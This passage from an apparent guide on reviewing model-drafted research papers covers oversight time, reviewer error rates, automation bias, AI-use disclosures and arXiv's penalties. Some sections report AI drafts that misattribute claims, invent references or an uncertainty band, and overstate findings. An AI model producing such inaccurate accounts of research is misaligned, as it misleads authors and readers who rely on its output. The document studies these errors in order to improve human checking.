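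These figures also leave out later test campaigns, so the full cost of checking was presumably higher. KAYROS can issue a certificate that a set of routes is the best possible. The project had to retract all 160 certificates for one family of test problems after a different search method found better routes for 43 of them. In a second incident, a search found a better solution than the one four separate runs had agreed was the best possible. The runs had different starting points and settings, but all four contained the same faulty step, which discarded the better route.

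After repairing the program, the team repeated the four-run procedure on 1,352 problems, confirmed 466 of 468 earlier certificates and withdrew the other two. The agreement between runs had taken a lot of computing time, but one better route was enough to disprove the result. A reviewer with limited hours may do better to look for a counterexample than to repeat the original calculation.

#### The AdaBoost counterexample

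*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of model time. AdaBoost is a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers. After adding each classifier, it gives more weight to the training examples that classifier got wrong. In 2012, researchers asked whether these weights always settle into a repeating cycle. GPT-5.4 Pro constructed a case in which they don't, while Claude Opus 4.6 summarised the attempts, criticised them and suggested directions.

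| Activity | Conversations | Prompts | GPT-5.4 Pro response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and failed attempts | 15 | 45 | 18 h 53 min |
| Construction and refinement | 20 | 67 | 32 h 41 min |
| Verification | 11 | 21 | 12 h 30 min |
| Total | 46 | 133 | 64 h 5 min |

GPT took 29 minutes 21 seconds on average to answer, and its longest answer took around two hours, so it made sense to explore several directions at once. Claude answered much faster and could summarise the work so far while GPT was still running.

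The 64 hours are the time the model spent answering. Nobody recorded the human hours, which were probably divided very differently between tasks. Verification took only a fifth of the model's time, but people spent over a month reviewing the argument and its supporting code, compared with about two weeks producing the solution with the models.

Before that review, both models criticised the proof in new conversations, and GPT revised it in response. This reduced false claims that the proof was correct but did not catch every error. Wang attributes the length of the review mainly to gaps and ambiguities in the models' presentation of the argument. A program now checks sixteen of the proof's finite statements with exact arithmetic, but a reader still has to confirm that each statement matches the step that relies on it.

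After submission, conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra made the proof much simpler, reducing the number of training examples in the counterexample from 10³⁰ to 2,500 and halving the number of regions that needed checking. An author who asks for a simpler argument before starting the human review might avoid some of that month of work. This is worth trying, although this project can't show how much time it would save.

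The work ran on ordinary subscriptions, but Wang estimates that GPT's answers would have cost about $1,250 at the prices charged to software developers, not counting the input, Claude's work or the later simplification.

#### The "Context Engineering" paper

*Context Engineering* (Calboreanu, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which documents to give a model with each request, and uses its own production as an example. Preparing the research material took about three hours over seven conversations, and designing the paper took 15 minutes. The model then wrote the first version in a single conversation of about 45 minutes. This draft had 5,316 words, eight tables, one figure and 22 references.

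Five audit passes on that version produced twelve findings. Three were critical:

- The draft credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a claim that practitioners need three to five iterations, but the source contained no such claim.
- It gave a headline figure of "80%+ first-pass quality" without explaining what had been measured.
- The numbers of tools did not add up.

Versions 1.1 and 1.2 fixed the critical and major findings and added five academic citations. Of the six revisions that followed, one restructured the paper, one came from another ten audit passes, one prepared the figures for printing, and one added five mathematical models. Another followed an audit by ChatGPT, which found inconsistent priority rules, overstated claims of novelty, and missing material on industry practice and security. The last followed a second audit with a different tool and dealt with inconsistent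 names, arithmetic and formatting.

Version 3.1 gives two apparently contradictory totals for its main result. The abstract reports that 110 of 200 interactions were accepted at the first attempt, but a later table divides 200 interactions into three groups with first-pass acceptances of 84, 50 and 8, which add up to 142. The two totals may use different definitions, but readers have no obvious way to reconcile them. Calboreanu doesn't report how long the six later revisions took, so the 45 minutes cover only the drafting.

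#### An account with no clear saving

In *Claude the scientist(?)*, the neuroscientist Mike X Cohen describes a paper on typing errors in a dataset of 236 million keystrokes. Claude wrote most of the text and the code, and Cohen ran the code himself to stay involved. He found some coding errors, and Claude found others in a new conversation.

The most important problem was conceptual. The data were heavily skewed, so some effects appeared or disappeared depending on whether the analysis used the mean or the median. Claude wrote in a passage of the post that it had reported an effect of about 85 milliseconds that came mostly from a minority of unusual events, and that Cohen noticed this by looking at the distributions.

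Each exchange was quick, but there were many, and Cohen isn't sure the project went faster than it would have without AI. He recorded no hours or versions and calls the account an anecdote. It is still useful to compare with Schwartz's tenfold estimate, since both were experienced researchers who checked the work closely.

### Why the counts can't be compared

The table puts the projects with published counts next to the climate assessment by Buck and colleagues.

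| Project | Result | What it counted | Human time | Model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | Physics paper | 110 drafts, 270 sessions, 51,248 messages | 50–60 hours of oversight | 36 million tokens |
| Rascoussier and colleagues | Software and initial report | 10,000 model calls | Over 100 hours of active work | 2.5 billion tokens, over $4,000 |
| Wang | Mathematical proof and paper | 133 prompts in 46 conversations | Hours not recorded; over a month to verify | 64 hours of GPT-5.4 Pro responses |
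| Calboreanu | Methods paper | 9 numbered versions | About 4 hours to the first draft; later time not reported | Not reported |
| Buck and colleagues | Climate assessment | 104 saved versions | 46 h 33 min logged in, by 13 people | Not reported |

Schwartz's project and the climate assessment both took about half an hour of human time per draft or version, but Schwartz's drafts had little in common with the assessment's versions. Schwartz was also checking the physics during his project, and one draft might differ from the next only in the position of a label. A version of the climate assessment usually combined several changes, and the team was mostly writing and assessing evidence. Calboreanu's nine versions were larger still, since a single one could add five mathematical models.

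Message counts are also a poor measure of human effort. Schwartz's project involved 51,248 messages. Over at most 60 hours, that would be about one every four seconds, so he can't have written or read most of them. They presumably include automatic exchanges between Claude and the tools it used to edit files and run code. By contrast, people wrote Wang's 133 prompts and waited about half an hour for each answer.

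Token totals aren't directly comparable either. KAYROS used an average of 250,000 tokens per call, while Schwartz's total works out at about 700 per message. One likely reason is that a coding tool resends much of the earlier conversation to the model with every call, and only some totals include this repeated text. The 70-fold difference between the two totals therefore doesn't mean that KAYROS involved 70 times as much work.

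The counts for one afternoon's work on the reminder paper can differ widely. Suppose the author sends five requests about the results section, the model saves a new version after each, and the author then reads the section once and accepts it. That makes five versions and ten chat messages, but only one revision cycle. If the model also opened files and ran scripts, the software might record a hundred messages.

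Human hours are the most useful of these measures, but they also need a definition, because "oversight", "active work" and time logged in to an editor can include different activities. An author who wants to learn from one project to the next could record the minutes spent reading, the minutes spent checking evidence, and the number of errors confirmed.

### Who publishes these figures

People are more likely to write about a project that worked. An author who gave up after 60 hours of corrections has no paper to describe and little reason to report the hours, so the average project could take more time to oversee than these accounts suggest.

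Schwartz and Rascoussier also had unusual advantages. Schwartz picked a problem he could solve himself, and Rascoussier had years of prototypes and nearly 3,000 research notes for the models to use. Someone who knew less about the subject would need longer to find the same errors, or might miss them and record fewer hours.

Several authors also had an interest in the outcome. Calboreanu was demonstrating his own method, and some of the climate study's authors worked for Google DeepMind. Schwartz's account appeared on Anthropic's website, and the physics blog post *AI and practice of theoretical physics* (2026) describes him as "not exactly unbiased". These interests cast more doubt on the estimated savings than on the counts, because the savings depend on how long each author imagines the work would otherwise have taken.

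### A cost model for an 8,000-word paper

The documented totals depend heavily on the project, so an author planning a review may do better to estimate the main tasks separately. For an 8,000-word paper that a model wrote from a person's research, one full reading takes 40 minutes at 200 words a minute.

Suppose the first draft goes through nine revisions, each of which changes a tenth of the text. The author could read all ten versions in full. Alternatively, the author could read the first draft, then only the changes in each revision, and finish with a full reading. The time for the second approach is

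reading time = (W / r) × (2 + k × f),

where *W* is the number of words, *r* the reading speed, *k* the number of revisions and *f* the share of the text that each one changes. With these values, it is 40 × (2 + 9 × 0.1) = 116 minutes. The paper also has 80 citations, and checking whether a source supports the sentence that cites it takes an assumed five minutes.

| Task | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
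| Ten full readings | 10 × 40 | 400 min |
| Full reading, nine readings of the changes, final full reading | 40 + 9 × 4 + 40 | 116 min |
| Checking 80 citations | 80 × 5 | 400 min |

Reading only the changes between the two full readings saves 284 minutes. The citations take up more than three-quarters of the remaining 516 minutes, and they would take longer than the reading unless the author slowed to 58 words a minute.

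The estimate of five minutes per citation matters much more. It is plausible if the full text opens at once and the passage is easy to find. At ten minutes each, checking the 80 citations would take 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours. At five minutes each, removing 20 citations that the argument doesn't need would save 100 minutes, almost as much time as all the reading takes.

Revisions can also force the author to repeat citation checks. If each of nine revisions alters the sentences around a tenth of 80 citations, the author has 72 more checks to do, which take 360 minutes at five minutes each. If the author wrote down the page number the first time, a repeat might take two minutes, for a total of 144. The author could avoid most of the repeats by waiting until the wording has settled before checking that each source supports its sentence.

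A second model's review costs little to run, but sorting through its comments would take a person hours. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper for about 30 cents. At six minutes per comment, sorting through them would take 306 minutes. Adding 116 minutes for reading and 400 for citations brings the total to 822 minutes, or about 14 hours.

This estimate assumes the results are sound. Schwartz spent about four times as long, and much of the extra time presumably went into checking the physics. If his paper was about this long, he can't have read all 110 drafts in full, because at 40 minutes each that would have taken 73 hours, more than his entire oversight time.

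When the model did the analysis, checking that analysis is likely to take longer than either reading the paper or checking its citations. The paper's length is a poor guide to how long, since an error in a one-line formula may take hours to find. The author can make a rough estimate by listing the results the conclusion depends on, checking one of them independently, and using the time that took to plan the rest.

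## Why human reviewers miss errors and what helps

An author can spend fourteen hours checking a draft and still approve a paper that contains mistakes. In controlled trials done long before language models could write papers, journal reviewers missed most of the errors, and approving a model's text adds some difficulties.

### How many errors peer reviewers find

The main evidence comes from a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues analysed how 607 of its reviewers did on three test papers (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008). The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each one.

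| Test paper | Major errors found, of 9 (average) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 29% |
| 2 | 2.71 | 30% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 33% |

Before the second paper, one group of reviewers attended a workshop and another worked through a self-taught package. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that the trained groups then found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months after the training, the benefit was no longer apparent. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, later concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied a lot.

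These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed, because some may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper. In an earlier *BMJ* trial, 221 reviewers commented on an average of about two of eight planted errors, and nobody found more than five. One of them later wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that they had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted.

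Stopping early can't explain all the misses, though. In the trial with 607 reviewers, the error they detected most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a study assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers identified it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Those others thought the papers were publishable, so they hadn't stopped early because of a fatal flaw.

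An author checking their own draft has the data and usually has more time than the *BMJ* reviewers, who spent just under two hours on a paper. The author should find more errors, but nobody seems to have measured how many more. In recent tests, the strongest models have found larger shares of planted errors than the *BMJ* reviewers did, though the papers and errors were different.

### Automation bias when approving edits

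Automation bias discourages people from reasoning about an output and verifying it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It easily affects someone reviewing a pull request, because the edit arrives as a finished sentence in the paper's style and can be approved with one click. To reject it, the reviewer has to open the results file, work out what the sentence should say and write a reason.

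The approver can accept a bad edit, such as the change from "suggests" to "shows" in the reminder paper. They can also miss an error that the model missed, such as the outdated "about an eighth" in the abstract.

#### The experiment with 2,784 participants

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people report fewer errors when they have to correct them. Participants recruited online each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure presented as an AI system's reading of it, which participants had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Some participants, chosen at random, also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

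The participants who had to enter a value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as an example of how mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias. But these participants also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). The extra work made people less willing to object, whether the figure was right or wrong. This is still a bad trade-off for a manuscript, because a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm.

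Some errors were much harder to catch than others:

| What was wrong with the figure | How often participants caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A value that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The 12% in the reminder paper was a real value from the wrong row. Participants caught most mistakes of this kind, but they had the table on the same screen. An author reading a paragraph has to find it. The definitions were also on every screen, which suggests that participants missed the last kind of error because they didn't understand the rule well enough to apply it.

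Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early experience with a system as a strong influence on later behaviour. The participants' attitude to AI did matter. Sceptics were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, even though they also rejected more correct ones. This comparison covers fewer than half of the participants, because the rest had not completed the survey on attitudes.

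Researchers checking their own paper may be less prone to automation bias than strangers doing a short task for pay. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four gave domain experts tasks that fitted their work, and evidence of bias was much weaker in the other studies with similar conditions. People with no stake in a task seem to put less effort into checking it. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so motivation may not fully explain the results.

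### Telling an author that a model wrote the text

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* tested whether people edit a text more thoroughly when they know a model wrote it. The 297 participants, who had a background in computer science, each edited three abstracts, either originals from published papers or versions by GPT-4o. About half knew which kind they had. All participants could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their work. The table shows the average size of the edits in characters.

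| Abstract | Source not stated | Source stated |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 310 | 248 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 245 | 211 |

Participants edited the human-written abstracts significantly less when they knew that people had written them, perhaps out of deference to the authors. They also edited the model-written abstracts less when they knew the source, but that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers accepted 77% of the edited model-written abstracts when the participants editing them had known the source and 71% when they hadn't. This difference could also be due to chance, or knowing the source could have led participants to make fewer but better edits.

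When participants weren't told who or what had written the abstracts, those with doctorates changed the model-written ones more than the human-written ones, while those with less education did the opposite. Experience may help people see past fluent wording, but the study measured how many characters participants changed, not how many errors they found. Most participants were still students, so "experts" describes them only loosely. Labelling a section "drafted by Claude" is honest and useful to co-authors, but these results give no reason to think it will make them check more carefully.

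### Confidence after a superficial check

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users and then watched 36 people supervise a coding agent. Several interviewees hadn't noticed they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, which for one of them was a citation to an article that didn't exist.

In the second study, each participant completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was sometimes correct and sometimes contained a defect. Some defects made an automatic test fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. Others were silent, meaning the code passed the test but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew the test covered only basic functions.

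They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high after a miss as after a success.

The time spent on each task was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself. Participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A long exchange with a model or a large number of commits is therefore poor evidence of a careful review.

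A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, although the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. If the pattern holds for manuscripts, a few clean diffs could make an approver less alert when a bad one follows.

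The study used code, where running an example can expose a defect. Papers allow fewer such tests, but reviewers can get similar false reassurance from basic checks. A manuscript can compile and have every citation in its reference list but still contain errors.

### Reviewing against a deadline

In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), twelve applied AI researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper, from idea to text. They could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked, and a silent observer in each team recorded what they did with the output.

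The observers logged 33 interactions with AI tools. The teams accepted one output, modified five and rejected none. For the other 27, the observers recorded no decision. The teams may have read some of these outputs and decided privately, or the observers may have fallen behind. But two of the three teams admitted that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting", and all three had trouble keeping up with the output. One team stopped using AI to design its experiment after about half an hour.

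Working in separate conversations made the problem worse. One participant brought back a summary of hypotheses, written by Claude, that teammates struggled to understand because it was full of unexplained acronyms. In another team, one member combined everyone's results using their own judgement. An automated system given the same problem produced a complete draft in the remaining time without human help, which shows how easily drafts can be produced faster than people can review them. Nobody scored the quality of that draft or of the teams' work.

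The sprint had no comparison group and an artificial deadline, so it can't show how many of the problems came from AI and how many from having 100 minutes to write a paper. Researchers without such a deadline also limit their checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, in which 54% of those who saved time with AI spent a quarter or less of the saved time checking its output.

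### Giving claims to people who can judge them

A reviewer can catch a substantive error only if they could have judged the claim without the model's help. Someone who doesn't know whether a statistical method suits the data can confirm that the text and the table agree, but not that the table is right. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that knowing how to use a model doesn't replace knowing the subject.

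Seniority is a poor guide to who should check each part of a paper. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted higher ratings. But *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites evidence that a background in statistical or epidemiological analysis does. Doing such analyses may teach a reviewer more than taking a course in them, but editors' ratings don't count the errors found, so neither result shows which reviewers find more errors.

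When people wrote papers themselves, somebody had to know enough about each part to write it. A model can write a competent-looking paragraph about a method that none of the co-authors understand, which affects how they divide up the manuscript. Gusev and Bernal Neira concede that they don't have the time to decide which of their agents' results deserve trust, and that for some results they may also lack the ability.

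Dividing the work by section can hide such gaps. Suppose a doctor reviews the introduction and discussion of the reminder paper and a statistician reviews the methods and results. The results contain the sentence "This reduction suggests that reminders are worth their cost." The statistician can check the 9% but doesn't know what clinics pay for missed appointments, and the doctor assumes the statistician has the results covered. Both approve their sections, but neither has judged the claim about cost.

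A safer approach is to list the main claims and note what knowledge is needed to judge each one. A claim that no co-author is qualified to judge needs an outside expert or should be cut. Asking the model to explain the method may help an author learn it, but a model that made a mistake in the draft can easily repeat it in the explanation.

### Changes with some experimental support

The clearest evidence is for forms that require an answer for each item. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a tool that took trained early-career reviewers through a reporting guideline for clinical trials, one item at a time. They identified 84% of the inadequately reported items, compared with 19% for the journals' usual reviews, but also wrongly flagged 37% of the adequately reported items, compared with 20% for the usual reviews. The tool is designed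 to find missing information rather than false statements, so the gain may not extend to wrong numbers or overstated claims.

Emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a checklist probably have little or no effect, according to Cochrane's summary of two studies with 421 manuscripts. An author could instead give the reviewer a form that asks which table row each percentage in the results came from. Blank entries would show the author which checks the reviewer skipped.

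The experiment by Beck and colleagues supports letting reviewers flag a problem without having to fix it. A co-author who suspects a sentence can open an issue, quote the sentence and ask "Is this right?", and whoever takes the issue finds the answer. This will produce more false alarms, since participants who didn't have to enter a correction also rejected more correct figures. That is acceptable as long as a person confirms each issue before anyone edits the paper.

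### Practices without a direct test

No controlled trials seem to have tested the following practices on model-drafted manuscripts. Some of the practices have indirect support, and all are easy enough to try.

An author can write down the expected result before reading the model's version. Someone who has looked at the analysis output and noted "about 9%, similar in all clinics" will probably question a draft that says 12%, while a reader with no number in mind is likely to accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to slow, deliberate thinking as a possible remedy for automation bias, and making a prediction requires some. The prediction should come from the data, not from what the author hopes to find. In Schwartz's case, the invented uncertainty band looked just as he had hoped, which made it harder to suspect.

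Recomputing a random sample of numbers needs no trial to show what it can detect, because the chances follow from arithmetic. Suppose a paper contains 100 numbers, 5 of them wrong, and the author recomputes 20. The chance of finding at least one wrong number is

1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) ≈ 68%.

If only one number in a paper is wrong, a random sample of one in five numbers has a 20% chance of including it. Even with 12 wrong numbers, about 6% of such samples would contain none of them. A sample with no errors is therefore decent evidence that the paper isn't full of wrong numbers, but weak evidence that any particular number is right. Reviewers should recompute the numbers behind the main conclusion whether or not they are in the sample.

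An author can measure their own recall by asking a co-author to plant ten mistakes in a separate copy of the draft, then reviewing that copy in the usual way. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes a similar but untested method for journal reviewers. If the author finds 6 of the 10 planted mistakes and 9 real ones, the draft contains an estimated 9 / 0.6 = 15 real errors, of which 6 remain. With only ten planted mistakes, the author's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which puts the total between about 10 and 34. The estimate also assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to find as the real ones.

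The exercise may be more useful for correcting overconfidence. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw their results after the first three tasks. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, but practice could also explain the improvement, and their confidence barely changed.

Reading less in one sitting is sensible advice, but there is little evidence for it. The same participants did better in the second half of their session, so six short tasks didn't obviously tire them, though a long manuscript might. No study here supports a particular word limit. An author could compare how many errors they confirm in the first and last thirds of a sitting, and set a limit if they repeatedly confirm fewer in the last third.

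Assigning one named person to each important claim at least makes it possible to see which claims nobody has checked. In the research sprint, most outputs had no recorded decision. Sankaran and Banerjee propose, as a hypothesis for future studies, that recording who owns each decision would lead teams to challenge more outputs. It helps most to list the name beside a specific claim and the evidence that person should open. Naming two people for the same claim may be worse than naming one if each assumes the other has checked it.

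A reader who took no part in the drafting doesn't know what the text was supposed to say, and so may notice an unexplained acronym or a missing step that the authors no longer see. But the *BMJ* reviewers were also outsiders, and they found only about a third of the major errors at best. An outside reader needs the data, the sources and a list of the claims to test. If asked only whether the paper reads well, they would be checking what a model-drafted paper is least likely to get wrong.

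## Reporting the review and answering for the text

Readers of a published paper can't see how its authors reviewed it. Many journals and conferences ask for an AI disclosure, a statement of how the authors used AI. Authors could use it to explain what they checked, but most of these statements are only a sentence or two long, at least in computer science.

### What readers should be able to reconstruct

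"The authors reviewed all text" could describe one quick reading for style or two weeks of comparing every number with the data. For a model-drafted manuscript, a useful statement answers four questions:

- Which model drafted which parts, and from what material?
- Who checked which parts, and against what?
- Which reported problems did the authors reject, and why?
- What did nobody check?

The statement for the reminder paper might read:

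> Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the introduction, results and discussion from the authors' notes and the analysis output. The first author compared every percentage with the results file. The second author read the cited passages in 34 of the 40 references and confirmed only that the other six exist. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the draft in a new conversation and raised 22 problems. The authors accepted nine and recorded their reasons for rejecting the other 13 in the project repository. Nobody checked the script that cleaned the appointment records.

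A reader who doubts the 9% now knows to start with the cleaning script. The rejected problems are worth publishing because a specialist may notice a valid one that the authors dismissed. Writing all this takes a few minutes if the edit history records who checked what, but an author working from memory months later would probably get some of it wrong.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, come close to this standard. They tested how well three Claude models reviewed 90 proposed software changes written by AI agents. Their note on AI use explains that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic, drew the figures and drafted the manuscript. Models also applied written rules to recheck which of the 90 changes were correct. Each of the three authors checked 30 of the changes, and the first author ruled on every proposed correction.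 Other models then classified the problems the reviewing models had reported, and the note states that "no person checked these codes".

A reader can therefore give the results different weights. People helped to check the labels behind the count of 55 wrong changes. Models judged that 146 of 205 rejections of wrong changes named the tested defect, but these models came from the same family as the ones under test and may make the same mistakes. The note is less helpful about the writing, because it ends with the usual assurance that the authors reviewed the text but doesn't explain what they compared it with.

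Readers also need to know what a check could have detected. Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes*, report this clearly for tests of Pulse, a program that simulates human physiology. They ran 1,280 simulations and searched the program's log for signs that it had rejected any of their settings. They found none, but a log search can't detect a setting that the program replaces silently, so they also compared the submitted values with the ones Pulse had stored. All 10,160 values that reached this comparison matched, and they explain why another 80 didn't reach it.

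An author could describe a model's review in the same way. A statement that the second model found no invented references is much stronger evidence if the model looked up every title in an index than if it only read the list.

### What computer scientists expect and what they disclose

Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, compared the disclosures researchers want with the ones they write. They surveyed 109 computer scientists and analysed 13,867 disclosure statements: 12,577 from papers submitted to ICLR 2026 (64% of submissions) and 1,290 from papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing (40% of accepted papers). Some of the other authors may not have used AI, so these figures don't show how many failed to disclose it.

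Of the respondents, 71% expected authors to accept responsibility for the work and 62% expected them to describe human oversight. Authors accepted responsibility in only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements. Nearly half of the ICLR statements listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, the detail respondents considered least necessary. At EMNLP, 91% of the statements were one or two sentences long, which leaves little room to explain who checked what.

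Respondents also rated how necessary it is to disclose AI use for 21 tasks, from 1 (not necessary) to 5 (always necessary). The table compares some of these ratings with how often the statements mentioned each task.

| Task | Necessity rating | ICLR statements | EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
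| Editing a paper for readability | below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclosed using a model to polish text, the use that worried readers least. Far more people use a model to polish text than to generate data, so this isn't evidence that authors concealed other uses.

Drafting parts of a paper scored about 2.95, close to the middle of the scale. Ratings rose by 0.49 on average when the model did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by 0.44 when a person did most of it and checked the output closely. A loosely supervised draft would score about 3.4, just under the 3.5 at which Mohapatra and Pruthi would make disclosure mandatory. The errors in unreviewed drafts are a good reason to make it mandatory anyway.

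The survey has some limits. Its respondents volunteered, so they probably care about disclosure more than most researchers do, and they disagreed widely. A Gemini model classified the statements, although its labels agreed well with human ones on a sample of 100.

#### One statement in 95 papers

One disclosure appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. Shared authorship did not account for the repetition, and a detector flagged the disclosure as AI-generated. In it, the authors described how they had used a language model to polish the writing, said the model had no role in the research, and accepted full responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi consider the disclosure comprehensive, but readers can learn very little about any one paper from a statement that fits 95 unrelated ones.

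Current rules give authors little help with reporting their review. Of 65 leading computer science conferences, 35 have a disclosure policy, and most of these policies borrow from four professional societies, none of which specifies what details to include. Mohapatra and Pruthi offer a template that lists the tasks, asks authors to describe their checks (for example, that two authors tested the generated code) and ends with a statement accepting responsibility. Adding the rejected findings and the unchecked parts would make it more useful. Authors can copy any template without thinking, but names, numbers and files are harder to copy from an unrelated paper.

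Authors who disclose that a model drafted their paper may face more sceptical reviewers than those who disclose only polishing. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite an experiment in which readers gave abstracts described as fully model-written the lowest ratings for quality and trust. But an honest statement at submission can help if a detector later exaggerates how much the model wrote.

### arXiv's one-year suspension

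arXiv requires authors to report significant use of generative AI, and everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit a model's output without checking it. He did so in a thread on the social network X, as Tay points out, not on a formal page of arXiv's website.

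The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check the output. 404 Media quotes examples from Dietterich that include invented references, a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, and a note telling the authors to fill in the real numbers from their experiments. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) describes the ban as covering errors, bias and misleading content from models in general, which matches arXiv's broader policy on authors' responsibilities. By Dietterich's wording, a wrong percentage in the reminder paper would be the authors' fault but wouldn't prove that nobody had checked the text.

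A moderator flags the paper and a section chair must then confirm the evidence, according to ETV Bharat (2026). The first confirmed offence leads to a one-year ban, which the authors can appeal. Dietterich announced that after the ban, the authors could post new papers on arXiv only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them.

By July, the condition was milder. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can request reinstatement after the year-long suspension. Depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv may ask them for peer-reviewed papers, and it typically lifts the restriction after three such papers.

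#### Co-authors who can't check everything

arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, which can seem unfair. The doctor on the reminder paper isn't qualified to check the statistics, and a student may have no say over references that a professor adds the night before submission.

However, the kinds of evidence Dietterich lists take little expertise to find. Any co-author can search for a chatbot's comment or look up a title, and joint responsibility gives each of them a reason to ask whether someone has. This reply is reasonable for a team whose members all see the final version, but weaker when someone changes the text after the others have approved it. A team should therefore let every author see the last diff before uploading the paper.

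arXiv makes some exceptions. Joint responsibility applies only to people who agreed to be authors, and Sigurðsson describes adding someone without their knowledge as major misconduct. For a team of thousands, arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to identify and sanction whoever posted the paper without clearance, although arXiv might suspend that person too. Sigurðsson did not describe a similar exception for a team of ten.

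#### A heavy penalty for a slip

A year without arXiv could seriously harm a young researcher in a field where colleagues rely on preprints, and one invented reference among fifty might be the only error the authors missed. Dietterich justifies the penalty by arguing that, if the authors didn't check the model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is too strong as a general claim, because authors who recomputed every number can still overlook a reference. It makes more sense as a rule for moderators, who can't repeat the analysis and have to judge the authors' care from what they can see.

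The evidence isn't always as conclusive as the rule requires. A leftover chatbot comment is hard to explain in any other way, but an author may have copied a nonexistent reference from another paper's list, as people did before language models. Such cases are the main reason to have a second person confirm the evidence and to allow appeals.

The penalty may also fall on only a few of the authors who deserve it. Times Higher Education reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. arXiv relies on a detection algorithm and complaints from readers. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that detection tools have a short useful life because models improve and users react.

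A low chance of getting caught is an argument for a heavy penalty. If arXiv caught one offending paper in 50, a year's suspension would average about a week per offending paper, and a month's suspension about 15 hours. A month's suspension might not persuade a careless author to check the text. A year's suspension might, but this argument doesn't show that it is fair, because the one author caught would lose a full year for something the other 49 also did.

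### A cap on submissions

On October 1, 2026, arXiv introduced a limit of two new submissions per person per calendar month. An older limit of three papers under consideration at once still applies. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv works out suitable practices for authors and improves its moderation.

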